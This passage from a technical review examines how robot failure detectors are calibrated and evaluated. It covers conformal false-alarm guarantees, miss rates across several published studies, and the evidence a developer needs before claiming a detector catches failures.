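| Error of the model's prediction | wrist | 7.5% | 80.3% |
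| Uncertainty of the model's prediction | wrist | 0% | 95.9% |

Four of these detectors raised exactly two false alarms in 80 successful runs, yet they missed between 4% and 68% of the failures.

A good model of successful runs isn't enough to catch failures. The best score in the table and the two worst all come from the same trained model and differ only in how they are calculated from it. The prediction error, for example, compares the new image with a single predicted image, so harmless variation can raise it too.

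Huang and colleagues adapted the rival scores to their own robots, and another team might have tuned them better. The exact ranking is therefore less certain than the size of the spread.

The choice of camera mattered about as much as the choice of score. Of the 60 failures in which the robot dropped the ring, gripped it insecurely or failed to line it up with the post, the detector caught none with the fixed camera and 52 with the wrist camera.

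### Staged and natural failures

Huang and colleagues sorted the failures into four categories. These are the misses for their own score:

| Kind of failure | Failed runs | Missed by wrist camera | Missed by fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to grasp or hold an object | 90 | 3 | 68 |
| Wrong position or alignment | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Disturbance in the scene | 80 | 1 | 18 |
| Faulty sensing or movement | 100 | 1 | 45 |

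The team staged 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by forcing the gripper open, pulling on the tissue or adding drops of blood to the images. The other 90 arose without interference. With the wrist camera, the detector missed 3 of the 230 staged failures (1.3%) and 11 of the 90 natural ones (12.2%). Seven of those 11 were among the 20 runs in which the robot didn't line the ring up with the post.

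The overall miss rate of 4.4% therefore depends on the mix of failures, which the team chose. We would expect the detector to miss about 12% of failures if a deployed robot failed only in the natural ways and in the same proportions, and about 35% if it failed only by misaligning the ring.

The high detection rate is still evidence about the failures in the test. Huang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 92.8% to 97.4% for the wrist camera. They also reshuffled the successful runs between calibration and testing 500 times, and the detection rate averaged 94.9%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky calibration set. Across four training runs of the model with different seeds, it averaged 93.4%. But all of these figures come from the same twenty types of failure, and the confidence interval doesn't account for any other type.

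### What 76% balanced accuracy means

Xu and colleagues report an average best balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, at α = 0.05. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so in simulation the two shares add up to about 152%. If 95% of successes passed without an alarm, the detectors missed about 43% of failures in simulation and 47% on real robots. If the detectors flagged more than 5% of successes, they missed fewer failures than this.

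These averages use the best score in each setting, which a developer can identify only after testing on failures. A developer who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse.

The hardware figures are also imprecise. In some settings the 20 test runs included only two failures, even though the team had put every recorded failure into the test set. Catching one more failure in those settings raises the power by 50 percentage points and the balanced accuracy by 25.

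Xu and colleagues also tested STAC, the score that compares a policy's successive plans. They show its power only in bar charts, but we can estimate it from numbers they print. For each task they give a weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = β × power + (1 − β) × share of successes without an alarm,

where β is the share of runs that succeed. This is the reverse of ordinary accuracy, in which power counts for little when failures are rare. For the tool-hanging task, in which the robot assembles a frame from several parts, β is 0.77 and STAC's weighted accuracy is 0.26. If 95% of successes passed without an alarm, as the calibration intends, then

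power = (0.26 − 0.23 × 0.95) / 0.77 ≈ 5%.

The table shows the same calculation for all four simulated tasks under familiar conditions. The last column is for a version of STAC that Xu and colleagues modified to use a time-varying threshold. The percentages in the last two columns are inferred from the published numbers and are not stated by Xu and colleagues.

| Task | Success rate | Failures in the test | Failures caught by STAC | Failures caught with a time-varying threshold |
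|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 90% | about 100 | 32% | 74% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 85% | about 150 | 34% | 36% |
| Assembling the frame | 77% | about 230 | 5% | 20% |
| Moving a can to another bin | 98% | about 20 | 30% | 21% |

On the frame task, STAC caught no more failures than a detector that raises alarms at random in 5% of runs would. The estimates assume that 95% of successes went unflagged, but changing that share has little effect. If it was anywhere between 90% and 100%, STAC caught between 4% and 7% of failures on the frame task, and its other three figures change by about one percentage point. The 30% figure for the can task is also uncertain because it represents only six of 20 failures.

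The estimates also depend on taking the printed formula for weighted accuracy literally. Xu and colleagues say that this metric reflects the true mix of successes and failures, which sounds more like ordinary accuracy. But if the score of 0.38 on the peg task, where 90% of runs succeed, were ordinary accuracy, STAC would have flagged at least 58% of the successful runs. Xu and colleagues instead report that STAC marked most runs on this task as successful.

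### The same score with another policy

*SAFE* compares STAC across several VLAs using the AUROC of the highest score in each run, given here as a percentage. A score unrelated to failure gets 50, because a failed run is then as likely to score below a successful one as above it. A score that ranks every failed run above every successful one gets 100.

*SAFE* split a standard set of ten simulated household tasks into those it used to train its own detector and those it held out. On the training tasks, STAC's AUROC was 83.07 with a VLA called π0-FAST and 46.55 with a related one called π0. On the held-out tasks, it was 85.31 with π0-FAST, the highest of any method in the comparison, and 47.91 with π0, the lowest.

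An AUROC near 50 means failed runs don't score higher than successful ones overall, but a detector could still catch some failures. If half the failures scored above every success and the other half below every success, the AUROC would be 50, yet a high threshold would catch half the failures. If scores for failed and successful runs are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 83.07 corresponds to a miss rate of about 61% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 46.55 corresponds to about 96%.

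Because sampling from a large VLA is slow, *SAFE* ran STAC with 10 sampled predictions per step, whereas Xu and colleagues used 256. That may have weakened the score, though *SAFE* used 10 samples for both policies. A simplified version of STAC that compares single predictions reached 68.46 with π0, so some of the difference between the two policies may come from how STAC measures consistency.

Some of the competing methods in that comparison also learned from failed runs. *SAFE* adapted logpZO by training one network on successful runs and a second on failed runs, then subtracting the second output from the first. It adapted random network distillation the same way, and its nearest-neighbour distances also compare a run with stored failures. The adapted logpZO reached 91.52 with π0-FAST on the training tasks, but that figure is little evidence of how well the version that Xu and colleagues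 train without failures would perform.

The ranking of scores can also reverse between tasks under the same policy. Seligmann and colleagues tested six detectors on real robots, with roughly 80 runs for each policy, and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the same as power.

With a VLA called X-VLA, STAC had the highest area of the six on a task with cups (0.98) and the lowest on a task with a drawer (0.18). A score that measures how unusual the VLA's internal features are had the lowest area on the cups task (0.78) but reached 0.90 on the drawer task.

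This area depends partly on how often the policy fails, so the two values for STAC aren't strictly comparable. But the failure rate can't explain the reversal, because all the detectors were tested on the same runs for each task.

Seligmann and colleagues combine the feature score with a consistency score that takes less compute, and raise an alarm if either crosses its threshold. The combination did well on most tasks, but with another VLA, π0.5, it reached only 0.63 on the cups task. None of these figures is a miss rate at a fixed threshold.

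### Adding a video monitor

When Agia and colleagues ran STAC alongside a vision-language model that watches video of each run, the share of failures each monitor caught depended strongly on the type of failure.

| Failures | STAC alone | Video monitor alone | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic behaviour while closing boxes, simulated | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Mostly a lack of progress on the task, simulated | 44% | 49% to 93% | 93% |
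| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The range in the second row is inferred. The pair raises an alarm when either monitor does, so the video monitor must have caught at least the 49% of failures that the pair caught but STAC missed. It can't have caught more than the pair's 93%.

The video monitor had more trouble with erratic failures because they are less obvious on video than a stalled arm. It also needed footage of the whole run. When Agia and colleagues gave the same model single images of the box task, it labelled every run a failure, including the successful ones.

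On the box task the video monitor flagged 9% of successful runs, compared with 6% for STAC and 13% for the pair.

The chair results come from 10 failed runs. The pair caught all 10, but a pair that misses a quarter of such failures on average would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

Agia and colleagues also tested six other scores computed from the policy's actions on the box task, all calibrated at the same 95th percentile of successful runs. Four missed between 0% and 8% of the failures. The other two each flagged only 4% of successful runs, slightly fewer than STAC, but missed 63% and 74% of the failures.

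### The shape of the threshold

FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. It caught about nine in ten failures in the paper's tests, but with a threshold that lacks the false-alarm guarantee, as the table shows. All three thresholds in the table come from successful runs, and the results are averages over five tasks and ten values of α between 1% and 10%.

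| Threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% |
| Time-varying, calibrated on whole runs | yes | 72% | 16% |
| Time-varying, calibrated separately at each moment | no | 91% | 35% |

The third threshold catches more failures largely because it is lower. It is lower because it limits false alarms at each moment but not over the whole run. The first two thresholds also flagged a larger share of successful runs than α, but the tests included unfamiliar conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

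The researchers chose the threshold type and the length of the time window over which each score is summed by comparing results on the test tasks. They did this for every detector they compared, so it doesn't necessarily favour their own, but it probably makes all the results look better than they would on new tasks. A developer without failed runs couldn't make this choice.

FIPER's overall average also combines very different results from individual tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 96% when the robot pushed a chair but 66% when it sorted blocks. STAC scored 88% on the chair task and 48% on the sorting task, slightly below the 50% it would have scored by never raising an alarm.

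No threshold shape works best everywhere. A time-varying threshold seems to have more than doubled the share of failures that STAC caught on the peg task. But when Huang and colleagues replaced their constant thresholds with time-varying ones, the miss rate of their wrist-camera detector rose from 4.4% to 12.5%. For the detector based on the spread of sampled actions, the miss rate rose from 71% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 17.5%.

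### Alarms that come too late

Some failures counted as caught triggered an alarm only after a successful robot would have finished the task. The table gives average times, in simulation steps, for Xu and colleagues' four tasks under familiar conditions. The timer column is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Task | Successful run finishes | Timer with 5% false alarms | STAC's alarm | STAC's alarm with a time-varying threshold |
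|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 151 | 184 | 352 | 119 |
| Hammer | 469 | 558 | 655 | 313 |
| Frame | 480 | 625 | 662 | 295 |
| Can | 116 | 139 | 384 | 306 |

The timer is the simplest one-class detector. It uses only elapsed time, and raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. (The times in the table assume that the lengths of successful runs are roughly normally distributed.) If every failed run lasts until the time limit, the timer catches every failure, and on all four tasks it would do so earlier than STAC's average alarm.

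The timer relies on the assumption that failures last longer than successes, so it doesn't contradict the proof that successful runs can't bound the miss rate. It would miss a robot that finished on time but put the nut in the wrong place, if nothing else stopped the run. It would also be little use for preventing damage, because the robot could have dropped the hammer several hundred steps before the timer ran out.

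A high detection rate that counts alarms at any point in a run is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested STAC and other scores both as running totals and as sums over a short recent window. The running totals could be more accurate, but they detected failures much later and worked best on tasks where failed runs were much longer than successful ones. The paper concludes that running totals recognise failures mainly by their length.

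It proposes a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. If a detector catches a failure 30% of the way through the maximum run length, the catch counts as 0.7 instead of 1. With this change, FIPER's average score falls from 0.78 to 0.65 and STAC's from 0.68 to 0.57.

GPT-4o, the vision-language model that Agia and colleagues used for most tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer a query. They accept this delay because they use the model mainly to detect when a robot has stalled or drifted off course, which they consider less urgent than erratic behaviour. On the box task, STAC raised alarms about 7 seconds into a failed run under familiar conditions, compared with 21 seconds for the video monitor.

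Huang and colleagues measured delays from the start of each failure. Human annotators judged when that was, except for failures staged in simulation, which kept their original labels. The wrist-camera detector took an average of 0.98 seconds to flag the failures it caught. It took 0.44 seconds when the robot dropped a needle and 3.44 seconds when the needle had started in an unfamiliar position.

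They counted an alarm as a detection only if it came at or after the onset of the failure, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues require it no later than the onset. An alarm half a second after the needle falls is a detection under the first rule but a miss under the second, so the same detector could have a miss rate near zero in one paper and near 100% in the other.

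## What must be added to bound the miss rate

Successful runs alone cannot bound the miss rate below 100%, so a developer who wants a lower bound than that must add information about failures. They can make an assumption about how the detector scores failures, combine unlabelled runs from deployment with a limit on how often the robot fails, or record and label some failures.

### Assuming that failures score higher

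A developer might assume only that failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones. The exact version of this assumption is stochastic dominance, which means that for every score t, a failed run is at least as likely as a successful run to score above t. Setting t to the alarm threshold shows that power is at least the false-alarm rate. A detector that interrupts 5% of successful runs therefore catches at least 5% of failures, so its miss rate is at most 95%.

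Dominance can't guarantee a lower miss rate than random alarms with the same false-alarm rate, because it allows failed runs to have exactly the same scores as successful ones. The bound depends on the actual false-alarm rate, which can be lower than the chosen α. With 50 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the conformal rule gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.9%, so the bound on the miss rate is 96.1%.

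*Outlier detection under False Omission Rate control* (Wawrzeńczyk and Mielniczuk, 2023) assumes that among outliers, larger p-values, which correspond to lower scores, are always rarer than smaller ones. This assumption is stronger than dominance, but it doesn't improve the bound, because the p-values of failures could still be almost evenly spread.

Even the dominance assumption can be false. It implies an AUROC of at least 50, but *SAFE* reports a lower value for STAC in tests with the policy π0.

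A developer gets a useful bound by assuming a minimum separation. Suppose failures score at least as high as successes would if every successful score were raised by d. Then, for a threshold τ,

power ≥ share of successful runs that score above τ − d.

The developer can estimate the right-hand side from successful runs. If the threshold is 50, d is 30, and 80% of successful runs score above 20, the detector misses at most 20% of failures.

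If the scores for successful and failed runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a developer whose detector has a 5% false-alarm rate must assume the means are at least 2.49 standard deviations apart to claim a miss rate of at most 20%. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the means must be at least 2.93 standard deviations apart.

Successful runs can't verify a separation of either kind, because it depends on how failures score. Sometimes the developer has a mechanical reason to expect one. For example, if the score measures how far the gripper has closed and the nut has slipped out, the gripper will close further by roughly the width of the nut. But this covers only failures with an empty gripper. If these make up 60% of all failures and the detector catches at least 80% of them, the guaranteed power is 48%. The developer also needs a source for the 60%, since it too is a fact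 about failures.

### Unlabelled runs and a limit on the failure rate

A robot in deployment produces many runs that nobody has labelled as successes or failures. The developer can still count how many of them triggered an alarm. Let a be the share of all runs that trigger an alarm, p the share that fail, and f the false-alarm rate. Every alarm comes from either a failed run or a successful one, so

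a = p × power + (1 − p) × f.

Solving for the power gives

power = (a − (1 − p) × f) / p.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on a = 8% of all runs, p = 10% of runs fail, and the false alarm rate on successful runs is f = 5%. In 1,000 runs there are 80 alarms. The 900 successful runs account for 45 of them, so the other 35 must come from the 100 failed runs. The power is therefore 35% and the miss rate is 65%.

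The developer needs to know how many runs failed but not which ones. In a factory, someone could count the badly assembled parts in the bin at the end of the day. But if the robot stops at every alarm, the count leaves out runs that would have failed. The detector should therefore run without stopping the robot while the developer collects these numbers.

An upper limit on p can be enough. The formula can also be written as

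power = f + (a − f) / p.

If a is greater than f, a lower failure rate p implies a higher power. In the example, a developer who knows only that p is at most 10% can claim a power of at least 35%. If p were 5%, the power would be 65%. A lower f also implies a higher power at the same alarm rate, so an upper limit on false alarms now helps to bound the miss rate.

If a is less than f, failures trigger alarms less often than successes do. An upper limit on p then gives only an upper limit on power, which doesn't limit how high the miss rate can be.

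When failures are rare, small errors in a and f cause large errors in the calculated power. With p = 10%, an error of one percentage point in a changes the power by 10 points, and the same error in f changes it by 9. If the 8% alarm rate came from 1,000 independent runs, a 95% interval for the power would extend from about 18% to 52%, even if the developer knew p and f exactly. Calibrating on 19 runs leaves f uncertain by several points, which makes the calculated power almost meaningless.

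The formula also requires successful runs in deployment to score like the calibration runs. If they raise false alarms more often, the developer will subtract too few and count the rest as detected failures. In the example, if new lighting had raised f to 8.9%, all 80 alarms would come from successful runs. The true power would be zero, but a developer still using f = 5% would calculate 35%.

The error can be much larger on tasks like the one with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where three detectors flagged every success. The policy succeeded in 41% of those runs, so a detector that flagged every success and no failures would have had an alarm rate of 41%. The formula with f = 5% would have put its power at 66%, when its true power was 0.

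A developer can guard against this by labelling some successful runs from deployment and measuring f again on them. This takes extra work but doesn't require any recorded failures.

### Setting the threshold from unlabelled data

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the same identity to choose a threshold. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means here that the bound holds with high probability over the data collected. The paper's example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples and may encounter species absent from its training data. The paper calls cases from these species aliens. The method takes one clean dataset with only known species and one unlabelled dataset in which a share p of the cases are aliens.

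For each score x, the method estimates the share of aliens that score x or lower:

share of aliens ≤ x = [share of mixed data ≤ x − (1 − p) × share of clean data ≤ x] / p.

It then picks the highest threshold at which this estimate is no more than a chosen level q. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if each dataset contains more than

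½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − p)/p)²

cases. For δ = 5%, ε = 5% and p = 10%, this comes to about 315,000 successful runs and another 315,000 unlabelled ones. If half of all runs failed, about 7,900 of each would do. If only 1% failed, the formula would require about 35 million of each.

Liu and colleagues found on artificial data that the theorem is fairly loose. They also tested the method on real datasets of hundreds to thousands of cases with a target miss rate of 5%, and it came close to that target on the larger ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets and was higher on images.

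The guarantee also holds if the developer knows only an upper limit on p, provided the score satisfies stochastic dominance. Liu and colleagues call such a score admissible and expect most reasonable detectors to qualify. But when they overstated p by at most one percentage point, the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points, while the detection rate rose by only 1 to 5 points.

Both versions assume that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data, although the proportion of aliens may change. Liu and colleagues say that this assumption doesn't suit adversarial settings, which would need a different form of safety guarantee.

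Wawrzeńczyk and Mielniczuk use unlabelled data and a known p to control a different quantity, the false omission rate. This rate is the share of unflagged runs that are failures, averaged over datasets. In the example with 80 alarms, 65 of the 920 unflagged runs are failures, or 7.1%. Like the unflagged-failure rate, the false omission rate tends to be low when failures are rare.

Their rule is approximate, and how well it works depends on the score. They tried five scoring methods on 30 datasets with a target of 10%. At least one method met the target on 20 datasets, but all five did so on only three.

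### Calibrating on failures

With labelled failures, a developer can apply the conformal rank argument to misses. Suppose they record m failed runs and raise an alarm whenever a new run scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of them. If a new failed run is exchangeable with these m, it scores below all of them, and is missed, with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With nineteen recorded failures, the miss rate is therefore at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets.

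Luo and colleagues prove a more general version for robot warning systems and conclude that bounding the miss rate at ε takes about 1/ε unsafe examples. They suggest collecting 50% more than that, or about 30 for a 5% miss rate, to limit needless warnings. Their experiments covered driving and robotic grasping. Most used about 50 unsafe examples, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many setups.

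With too few failures to calibrate on, a detector must raise many false alarms to guarantee a low miss rate. Luo and colleagues show that a warning rule based only on the ranking of m unsafe scores can't guarantee a miss rate of ε without a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (m + 1)ε. With nine failures and a 5% target miss rate, such a detector would have to interrupt at least half of all successful runs.

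Calibrating on more failures removes this penalty but not the overlap between the scores of failed and successful runs. Suppose both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and failures score 2 higher on average. A threshold that catches 95% of failures then interrupts 36% of successful runs. If failures score only 1 higher, it interrupts 74%.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* learns the score from the failures too. A person watches the robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The system saves the robot's state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of a saved state. The system calculates this distance by comparing the saved states with one another, so it needs no separate set of failures for calibration.

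The guarantee covers the state at which the person would have stopped the robot, so the alarm might not sound before the robot reaches that state. To get an earlier warning, the person can save a state from several time steps before the failure.

These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, so a developer who calibrates on 19 failures has a 38% chance of a true miss rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that an average guarantee may be good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one near-collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

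*PAC-Wrap*, the method from Li and colleagues, gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set the developer collected. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 labelled failures, just as the equivalent guarantee on false alarms requires 59 successes. Luo and colleagues estimate that such guarantees need on the order of 1/ε² failures, and the inequality they use gives about 600 for the same claim. The exact binomial calculation requires far fewer when the detector catches every calibration failure.

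*PAC-Wrap* also sets a threshold to limit false alarms, and the two thresholds may conflict. Suppose the threshold must be at least 40 to keep false alarms to 5% of successes, and at most 60 to keep misses to 5% of failures. Any threshold from 40 to 60 then meets both limits. But if it must be at least 60 to limit false alarms and at most 40 to limit misses, no threshold meets both.

*PAC-Wrap* can then decline to classify anything that scores between 40 and 60. This isn't much use to a robot in the middle of a task, since handing the decision to a person also interrupts the task. If it doesn't decline, the method relaxes both limits until they are compatible. On three datasets, Li and colleagues had to raise the limit from 5% to 15%, 25% and 35%.

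### Testing both limits on a robot policy

Podolinsky and colleagues apply the same idea to VLAs. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that computes a failure score from the numbers inside a VLA. To set its threshold, they use Learn-then-Test, a method that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate, which is the share of failures flagged no later than their onset. The method then works as follows:

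1. Take 181 candidate thresholds and assume that each one breaks at least one of the two limits.
2. For each threshold, count the false alarms among the successful calibration runs and the early detections among the failed ones.
3. Calculate how likely results at least this good would be if the threshold just broke one of the limits, and use the larger of the two probabilities.
4. Accept the threshold only if this probability is very small. The cut-off allows for the number of tests, so that with 90% confidence every accepted threshold meets both limits.
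5. Use the accepted threshold that caught the most calibration failures early. If the method accepts none, it abstains and returns no threshold.

The cut-off in step 4 is 0.25%, which is strict for a small calibration set. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm limit of 10%, a threshold passes only if it flags at most one of those runs and also flags enough failures to meet the miss-rate limit.

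Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 14 splits of the data. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. They list no certified splits at a false-alarm limit of 10%. At higher limits, the method abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14. For every certified split, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. The last two columns of the table show how often they held on unfamiliar tasks.

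| False-alarm limit | Minimum early detection | Certified runs (of 14) | False-alarm limit held, unfamiliar tasks | Early-detection limit held, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 40% | 90% |

These limits are weak. A minimum early detection rate of 35% lets the detector miss up to 65% of failures, counting late alarms as misses, and the false-alarm rate can be as high as 20%. Actual results on familiar tasks were better: in the runs certified at those limits, the detector caught 58% of failures early on average and flagged 10% of successes.

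The number of abstentions is less informative than it seems because, for each false-alarm limit, Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest early-detection limit that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. The method therefore couldn't abstain on more than 7 of the 14 runs in any row of the table. A developer who needed 90% early detection would probably see the method abstain far more often.

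On familiar tasks, the ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs. But its guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate, which was 19.2% at a limit of 20%, so the guarantee held. On unfamiliar tasks, the conformal threshold met the 20% limit in 21% of runs, compared with 71% for Learn-then-Test. Learn-then-Test probably did better because its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was well below the limit, so the rate could rise without exceeding it.

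A developer who has bounded both error rates can also bound the share of alarms that are correct, but this bound depends on how often the policy fails. For a policy that failed in about 58% of its simulated runs, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms are correct when the error rates are limited to 20% and 35%. For a policy that fails in 10% of its runs, the same limits guarantee only 16%.

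The real-robot data had enough failures for this method but too few successes. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 attempts, of which 254 failed. After they divided the data for training and testing, only 12 to 14 successes were left for each calibration. They report that this was too few to certify any pair of limits in at least half of the runs.

### Which failures the bound covers

A bound calibrated on failures covers only new failures drawn in the same way as the calibration failures. The theorem therefore does not cover the results on unfamiliar tasks, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as trends rather than precise rates. Six of the 14 runs shared two sets of unfamiliar tasks, so the percentages are based on only ten different sets.

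The mix of failures can change greatly even when the model stays the same. In the simulated tasks, the most common failure was acting on the wrong object, at 37% of failures. When Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned the same VLA for a real robot, 57% of its failures were failed grasps and only 1% involved the wrong object. We can therefore infer little about the miss rate on the second mix from a miss rate certified on the first.

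Suppose a detector catches every failure in which the nut slips out and none in which the robot grips it askew. If 5% of the calibration failures are askew grips, the miss rate is 5%. If a new batch of nuts makes askew grips half of all failures, the miss rate rises to 50%, although neither the detector nor the threshold has changed.

Staged failures are easier to collect but may differ from natural ones. In Huang and colleagues' surgical-robot tests, the wrist-camera detector missed natural failures about nine times as often as staged ones. A developer who had calibrated only on staged failures could have certified a miss rate that didn't hold for natural ones.

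Failures collected in deployment can also be unrepresentative. If the detector stops the robot at every alarm, the only failures recorded are the ones it missed. These score lower than typical failures, so calibrating on them would set the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms. Running the detector without stopping the robot avoids this, but it means letting the robot fail.

Retraining the policy may change how it fails, and the developer then needs new failures to calibrate on. Luo and colleagues argue that collecting them is feasible because their method needs few. That is reasonable for a robot that drops nuts in a test cell, but 30 new examples of a rare and dangerous failure could be very hard to get.

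## What a developer can truthfully claim

A developer with too few recorded failures to bound the miss rate can still make several true claims about a detector. The table lists some common claims, with invented numbers, and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm | At least 19 successful runs from the same conditions |
| At most 3% of runs fail without triggering an alarm | A count of every validation run, for example no failures in 100 |
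| The detector caught 15 of the 20 failures in a test | The detector's scores on those failed runs |
| A run without an alarm is less likely to fail than an average run | Evidence that failed runs trigger alarms more often than successful ones |
| At least 70% of alarms are correct | Limits on both error rates and a lower limit on the failure rate |
| The detector misses at most 5% of failures | 59 failures like those expected in use, all caught (for 95% confidence), or an assumption about how failures score |
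| The detector catches failures of every kind | No number of test runs is enough |

### Writing out the false-alarm claim

One-class calibration alone supports only the first claim, and only for new runs that succeed and are exchangeable with the calibration runs. A complete statement therefore has to describe those runs. For example, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* calibrates a detector on 20 successful runs in which a real robot arm puts a green cup in a box. Written out in full, the claim would be roughly this:

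> A successful run has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm when this version of the policy is putting the green cup in the box and the cup starts at a random position in the same area. The threshold is the highest score from 20 successful runs, and the 5% is an average over all possible sets of 20 such runs.

The number of runs matters because, with 20, there is a 12% chance that the true rate is above 10%. The cup's colour matters because the paper's 50 test runs use a black cup, so the claim covers none of them. The policy version matters because a retrained policy may succeed just as often but move differently, which can change the detector's scores.

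The 5% bound applies only to successful runs, a condition that is easy to lose in a summary. The claim that "at most 5% of all runs trigger an alarm" would be false for a good detector on a policy that often fails.

### What silence means

Someone working next to the robot may care more about what it means when the detector raises no alarm. If f is the policy's failure rate, then

P(failure | no alarm) = f × miss rate / [f × miss rate + (1 − f) × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

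One-class calibration allows any miss rate up to 100%. For a policy that fails in 10% of its runs and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of failure after a silent run can therefore be as high as

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%.

Without a detector, the probability of failure was 10%. A silent detector does not guarantee a lower risk. In this worst case, the risk is slightly higher in silent runs, because the alarms have removed some successes from those runs but no failures.

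| Miss rate | Probability of failure after silence, if 10% of runs fail | If 50% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| 95% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The false-alarm guarantee does limit how misleading the absence of a flag can be. If a detector flagged every success and no failures, every unflagged run would be a failure. With a detector that flags at most 5% of successes, nearly all unflagged runs can be failures only if nearly all runs are failures.

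In new conditions, however, the guarantee no longer applies, and the failure rate may be very different. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports results for π0.5, a VLA, on ten simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 95.4% of runs under familiar conditions but in only 11% after the objects' positions changed. If a detector missed every failure, the chance that a run without an alarm had failed would be about 5% under familiar conditions and at least 89% after the change.

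These figures are for complete runs. Partway through a run, a bystander may learn even less from the absence of an alarm, because some detectors, such as STAC, react slowly.

### Counting every validation run

Every unflagged failure counts as a policy failure, so the rate of unflagged failures across all runs can't exceed the policy's failure rate. A developer who has counted every validation run can use this to claim an upper bound on the unflagged-failure rate.

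Suppose the robot completes 100 independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3% of runs under these conditions fail without triggering an alarm.

This figure would be the same if the detector were turned off. A developer who advertised the detector as having "fewer than 3% undetected failures" could be making a literally true claim, but would be crediting the detector with the policy's reliability.

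The claim also requires a record of failed runs, which a developer collecting only successes may not keep. Twenty successful calibration runs might have taken 20 attempts or 200. With 20 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, while with 200, the robot failed in 90% of them. The false-alarm guarantee is the same either way.

If the robot fails during validation, the developer can also record which failures triggered an alarm. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, the robot failed 100 times and the detector missed 40 of those failures. Counting all 100 failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 11.7% on the unflagged-failure rate. Counting only the 40 misses lowers the bound to about 5.2%, and this reduction is due to the detector. A developer who wants to claim that alarms prevent harm should count alarms that come too late as misses.

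### Reporting tests on failures

A developer who has tested the detector on failed runs should give the number of failures and the number caught. Summary scores can hide both. In the test with the black cup, the robot succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times, and the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.825. Four different results would give exactly this score:

| Failures caught, out of 20 | Successes flagged, out of 30 | Miss rate |
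|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 5% |
| 17 | 6 | 15% |
| 15 | 3 | 25% |
| 13 | 0 | 35% |

If the third row were the true result, a clear report would give the detector's results as 15 of 20 failures caught (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%) and 3 of 30 successes flagged (10%, with an interval of 2% to 27%). A reader could then see that the test was too small to distinguish a fairly good detector from a poor one.

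The developer should also break the result down by type of failure and count staged and natural failures separately. For the 20 misaligned rings in Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, the 95% interval for their best detector's miss rate is 15% to 59%. Even when a detector catches all 10 failures of one type, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that type is 26%.

Results can also vary widely between conditions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a detector in simulation on twelve combinations of tasks and changes. Its balanced accuracy averages 0.760 but ranges from 0.613 to 0.905, and both the lowest value and one of the highest come from tests with moved objects. The paper gives all twelve results, so a reader can look up the one closest to their own robot's conditions.

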